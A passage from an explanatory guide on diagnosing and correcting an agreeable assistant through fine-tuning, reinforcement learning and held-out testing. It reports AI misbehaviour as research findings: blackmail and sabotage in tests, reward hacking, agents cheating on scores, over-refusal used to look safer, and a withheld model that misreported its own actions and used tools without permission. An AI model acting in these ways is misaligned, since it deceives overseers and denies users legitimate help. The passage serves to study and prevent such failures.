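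The trial still shows that the assistant knows many of the facts and can correct people when told to. The prompted assistant can therefore write training examples or serve as the teacher in on-policy distillation. If the instruction had changed nothing, missing knowledge would have been a more likely explanation.

### How often does it already behave well?

The developer should sample each prompt many times and record the results for each prompt separately, because two very different assistants could both correct false claims 10% of the time on average. One might correct each of 200 claims in a tenth of its attempts, while the other might always correct the same 20 and never correct the remaining 180. In reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per prompt, 81% of the first assistant's groups of rollouts would contain both corrections and agreements, so they could change the model. None of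 the second assistant's groups would contain both.

A few failures do not show that a behaviour is absent. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 17% after 16 failures and 1% after 300.

Suppose the developer samples 16 replies to each false claim and also asks a neutral question about each fact. The assistant answers the neutral question incorrectly for 20 claims. It answers correctly for the other 180, but corrects only 110 of those claims in at least one of the 16 replies. Reinforcement learning could start on those 110 immediately. The other 70 probably need written examples first.

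The 20 missing facts are a separate problem. Rewarding the assistant for contradicting users about things it doesn't know would teach it to object without a reason. The developer could give it a search tool, train it on documents that contain the facts, or teach it to admit it isn't sure.

### Can someone write, recognise or test the behaviour?

Different parts of the behaviour suit different ways of specifying it. A judge with a stored answer can check whether a reply corrects the claim. The prompted assistant can write most of the example corrections, and a stronger model can improve them. Comparisons between replies would become useful if users complained about the tone once the facts were right.

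If the assistant already corrected everyone and the complaint was instead that it sounded like a schoolteacher, the developer would start with comparisons and a reward model.

### What is causing it?

Kutasov and colleagues describe a four-step procedure that is now standard for Anthropic's team. The researchers propose a root cause for the bad behaviour and run experiments to test it. They then try solutions, looking for one that also works on a held-out evaluation. Finally, they apply the solution in a large training run and check for the expected improvement and any unexpected changes.

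The simplest experiment is an ablation, which compares two training runs that differ only in whether they include one suspected cause. For example, if researchers suspect a particular reinforcement learning environment, they train one model with it and one without it.

The agreeable assistant's developer tests three possible causes, which are a reward that favours agreement, gaps in the training data, and expectations from pretraining. Such a reward may have made GPT-4o too agreeable before its rollback. To check for this cause, the developer tests copies of the model saved after each stage of training. Suppose the assistant corrected 30% of false claims after supervised fine-tuning but only 10% after reinforcement learning. The developer then compares pairs of replies that differ only in whether they correct the user, and finds that a reward based on user ratings gives the agreeing reply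 the higher score in 70% of the pairs.

That makes the ratings a likely cause of the drop, but other rewards may outweigh them. The developer therefore repeats the reinforcement learning without the ratings. If the new assistant corrects 28% of false claims, the ratings account for 18 of the 20 lost points. Repeating both runs with different random seeds would show whether a difference that large could be due to chance.

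Removing the ratings still leaves the assistant far from 95%, so the developer looks for gaps in the training data. Suppose the assistant now corrects 60% of medical myths in chats but only 5% of wrong figures in documents. The developer trains one copy on a few hundred examples of corrected documents and another on the same number of ordinary editing examples. If only the first copy improves, a lack of corrected documents in the original training data is a plausible cause.

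The effect of expectations from pretraining is harder to isolate. The developer can give the assistant a different name and see whether it agrees more often, since Claude misbehaved more under other names. The developer can also train the base model on documents about AIs that correct people, then repeat exactly the same fine-tuning. Any consistent difference from a model trained without the documents must come from what the model learned from them.

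These experiments can mislead because a remedy may work without reversing the original cause, as aspirin does for a headache. Better examples and documents reduced Claude's misconduct, but that alone does not prove that gaps in its safety training caused it. Kutasov's team also pointed to the fall in misconduct during reinforcement learning, but those runs used only environments that target harmlessness, not coding or other capability tasks. They are better evidence against a faulty harmlessness reward than against bad habits spreading from capability tasks.

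### Which is the cheapest stage that reaches the cause?

For this assistant, the developer should first remove the user ratings from the reward. If the ratings stayed, reinforcement learning would push the assistant back towards agreement even after training on corrected examples. The developer should then use supervised fine-tuning on examples from the settings that earlier training missed. Continued pretraining would be needed only if the assistant still reverted to agreement in unfamiliar settings. The diagnosis does not justify a new base model.

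The choice also depends on how widely the change must apply. An adapter trained on medical claims may be enough for one customer's medical helpline, but a general assistant needs examples across subjects, formats and tools. If customers will fine-tune the weights, the developer has more reason to introduce the behaviour before post-training, and should test whether it persists after a typical customer's fine-tuning.

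| What the developer finds | Where to start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt works, and the developer controls every prompt | Keep the prompt | It fails in long or unusual conversations |
| The behaviour is rare, but a person or model can write good examples | Supervised fine-tuning | The model copies the writer's habits and loses other skills |
| People can recognise a good response but not define it | Comparisons, with a reward model or DPO | Training amplifies the labellers' mistakes |
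| A clear test exists, and most prompts yield some successes | Reinforcement learning with an evaluator | Reward hacking |
| A clear test exists, but successes are very rare | Supervised fine-tuning, then the evaluator | Poor examples give the second stage a bad start |
| An existing reward favours the fault | Remove or correct it and repeat the reinforcement learning | Another reward has the same bias |
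| The model reverts to old expectations in new settings | Varied examples, then documents in continued pretraining | Conflicting examples later undo the effect |
| The model must not have certain knowledge | A new base model trained on filtered data | High cost and the loss of useful knowledge |

Several rows can apply to one model. The agreeable assistant needs a corrected reward, varied examples and then an evaluator.

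### When supervised fine-tuning should come first

Reinforcement learning needs prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If a response succeeds with probability p, the share of 16-rollout groups that contain both results is:

share = 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

The share is 15% when p is 1%, 81% when p is 10% and almost 100% when p is 50%. It falls back to 15% when p is 99%.

Supervised fine-tuning can move a model out of the low end of this range. Suppose the prompted assistant writes 1,000 replies, half of them to true claims, and a stronger model rewrites them. The developer deletes the instruction and fine-tunes the assistant on the rewritten replies. Suppose the assistant then corrects 85% of false claims and accepts 97% of true ones. If its success rate is about the same on every claim, 93% of the groups for false claims still contain both successes and failures.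 Reinforcement learning can therefore use most of these groups to penalise the remaining mistakes in the assistant's own replies.

The fine-tuning examples can also settle the output format before an evaluator has to read it. They are quick to revise, so the developer can discover bad instructions before running rollouts. If fine-tuning alone reaches the target on a fresh test, reinforcement learning may be unnecessary.

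The developer can skip supervised fine-tuning when the model already succeeds on most prompts and its answers are in a usable format. Skipping it avoids teaching the model someone else's style and lowers the risk of forgetting. The developer could begin reinforcement learning on the 110 claims that this assistant sometimes corrects, then check whether it starts to correct the other 70. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero, which learned to reason well but wrote answers that were hard to read.

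### Why the training scorer must not be the final test

Suppose the judge used in training gives the finished assistant a score of 96% for correcting false claims. People then grade its replies to new claims on new subjects and find that it corrects 88%. The developer reads the failures and finds replies that say "That's a myth" and then give advice that assumes the myth is true. The training judge had passed replies like these because it checked only for the correction.

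Using the same judge for the final test would have hidden the fault, because training also increases the share of replies that the judge wrongly passes.

Choosing the best of many versions also inflates its score, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose 20 versions of the assistant would each correct 90% of false claims in the long run. On a test of 200 claims, chance alone moves each result by about two percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average. The developer would choose that version and believe it had gained four points, but its expected score on a new set of claims would still be 90%.

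The developer therefore needs separate sets of material for training, for comparing versions and for the final test. The final set should use different scenarios from the other two, and preferably a different grader. If the developer keeps revising the model after seeing the final result, that set becomes another set for comparing versions, and the next decision needs a new final set. Training on close copies of the test would spoil it even faster.

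Even a held-out test covers only some scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on their blackmail and sabotage tests to zero, but they say this does not guarantee how the model will behave in other situations.

### Ten failures and 1,601 attempts to fix them

Testing one remedy after another is slow for people, so researchers have begun to automate it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

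Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result with one another. They could not see the test questions or train on text written by themselves or by a larger model. Another model checked their code before each run.

The agents' score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result they had closed on each test:

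share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five tests, so a method had to improve every test score to get an overall score above zero.

The researchers had good reason to use several tests. When they had a team of agents improve scores on only one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2.0% on a second test and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). In the main experiment, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

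No single method worked best for every behaviour. Of the 1,601 proposals, 56% mainly used supervised fine-tuning and 28% mainly used preference methods such as DPO. Reinforcement learning was rare because of the 30-minute limit. For power-seeking, 95% of the proposals used preference methods. For jailbreaks, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference methods partway through, when preference methods began to score better.

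The winner for deception closed 82% of the gap in Gemma-2-2B using the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss and a rank-8 adapter. Its roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples included matched pairs of passages that differed only in whether a statement was true. The model continued the false version by correcting the statement and giving its own answer, and the true version by just giving its answer, so it could not succeed on both by contradicting everything. The agreeable assistant's developer could build pairs about knuckle cracking in the same way.

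Sycophancy was harder to change. The researchers repeated the search on Qwen3.5-2B with different restrictions on the training method. One test measured whether the model changed its feedback on a piece of work to suit the user's opinion of it. Another, ELEPHANT, measured whether the model sided with users who described a personal conflict.

| What the agents could use | Overall share closed | Feedback | ELEPHANT |
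|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

The KL term compared the trained model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original. It could keep the model close to the original on ordinary prompts, or teach it to answer a prompt containing the user's opinion as the copy would answer the same prompt with the opinion removed. The overall winner first made the copy less sycophantic through activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity along a chosen direction, and then trained the model to match the steered copy.

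A third test, the closest to the knuckle case, measured whether the model gave up a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. The overall score is a geometric mean, so for it to be only 26.4%, the winner must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on that test.

In these experiments, where the agents were not allowed to use a capable model to rewrite examples, the choice of training objective mattered more than freedom to construct new data. The results do not show that supervised fine-tuning is a poor remedy for sycophancy in general, because Anthropic's most effective examples depended on careful rewriting by such a model, and each condition here was a single search on a very small model.

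Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

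Along with the improvements, instruction following fell in the selected model for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check on general abilities did not screen out these losses because, with only 200 prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A developer who copies this procedure needs a larger test of the abilities that users depend on.

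Refusing more requests was an easy way for a model to look safer. In a week-long search on a model with 32 billion weights, the top version scored 48.0 on a measure covering ten kinds of harm, but it failed the check on refusals because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed the check scored 21.6.

The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method.

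In a more ambitious trial, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, that early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the agent used the same audit to choose among more than 50 solutions, while Anthropic's production training had to achieve much more than a good score on that audit.

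All of this work relied on failures that someone already knew how to measure, such as leaving false claims about arthritis uncorrected. An agent cannot work on a kind of flattery that nobody has thought to test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks where results are hard to judge, automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

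### Repairing a model or withholding it

If a model fails its final tests, the developer can try to repair it or decide not to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) gives the reasons in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, drawing on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

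Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, so users would supervise it less, which makes both faults more serious. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company said it would work on the safety of future models instead.

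These statements describe the faults but not their cause, so they do not show whether a repair would have been practical. OpenAI had attributed the better alignment of the earlier GPT-6 Astra to changes at many points in its training, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Finding the cause of the faults in its successor might have taken a long time, because they could have entered at any of those points.

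OpenAI did repair a narrower fault in its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), outside testers received early access on 26 October. One variant, tested without the separate filters for biological risks, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. The testers reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request in the test, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

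A model that scores perfectly on a test that had already exposed the fault may still fail on different requests, so this kind of repair also needs a new test. The fault was still much more limited than dishonesty about the model's own actions, which could affect almost any task.

The release decision also depends on which model users would otherwise have. If a new version of an agreeable assistant corrects 88% of false claims, it misses its target of 95% but is far better than the current version, which corrects 10%. Releasing it while work continues would be reasonable if nothing else has become worse. But if the new version has also started telling users that it checked sources it never opened, the developer should keep the old one in service until that is fixed.
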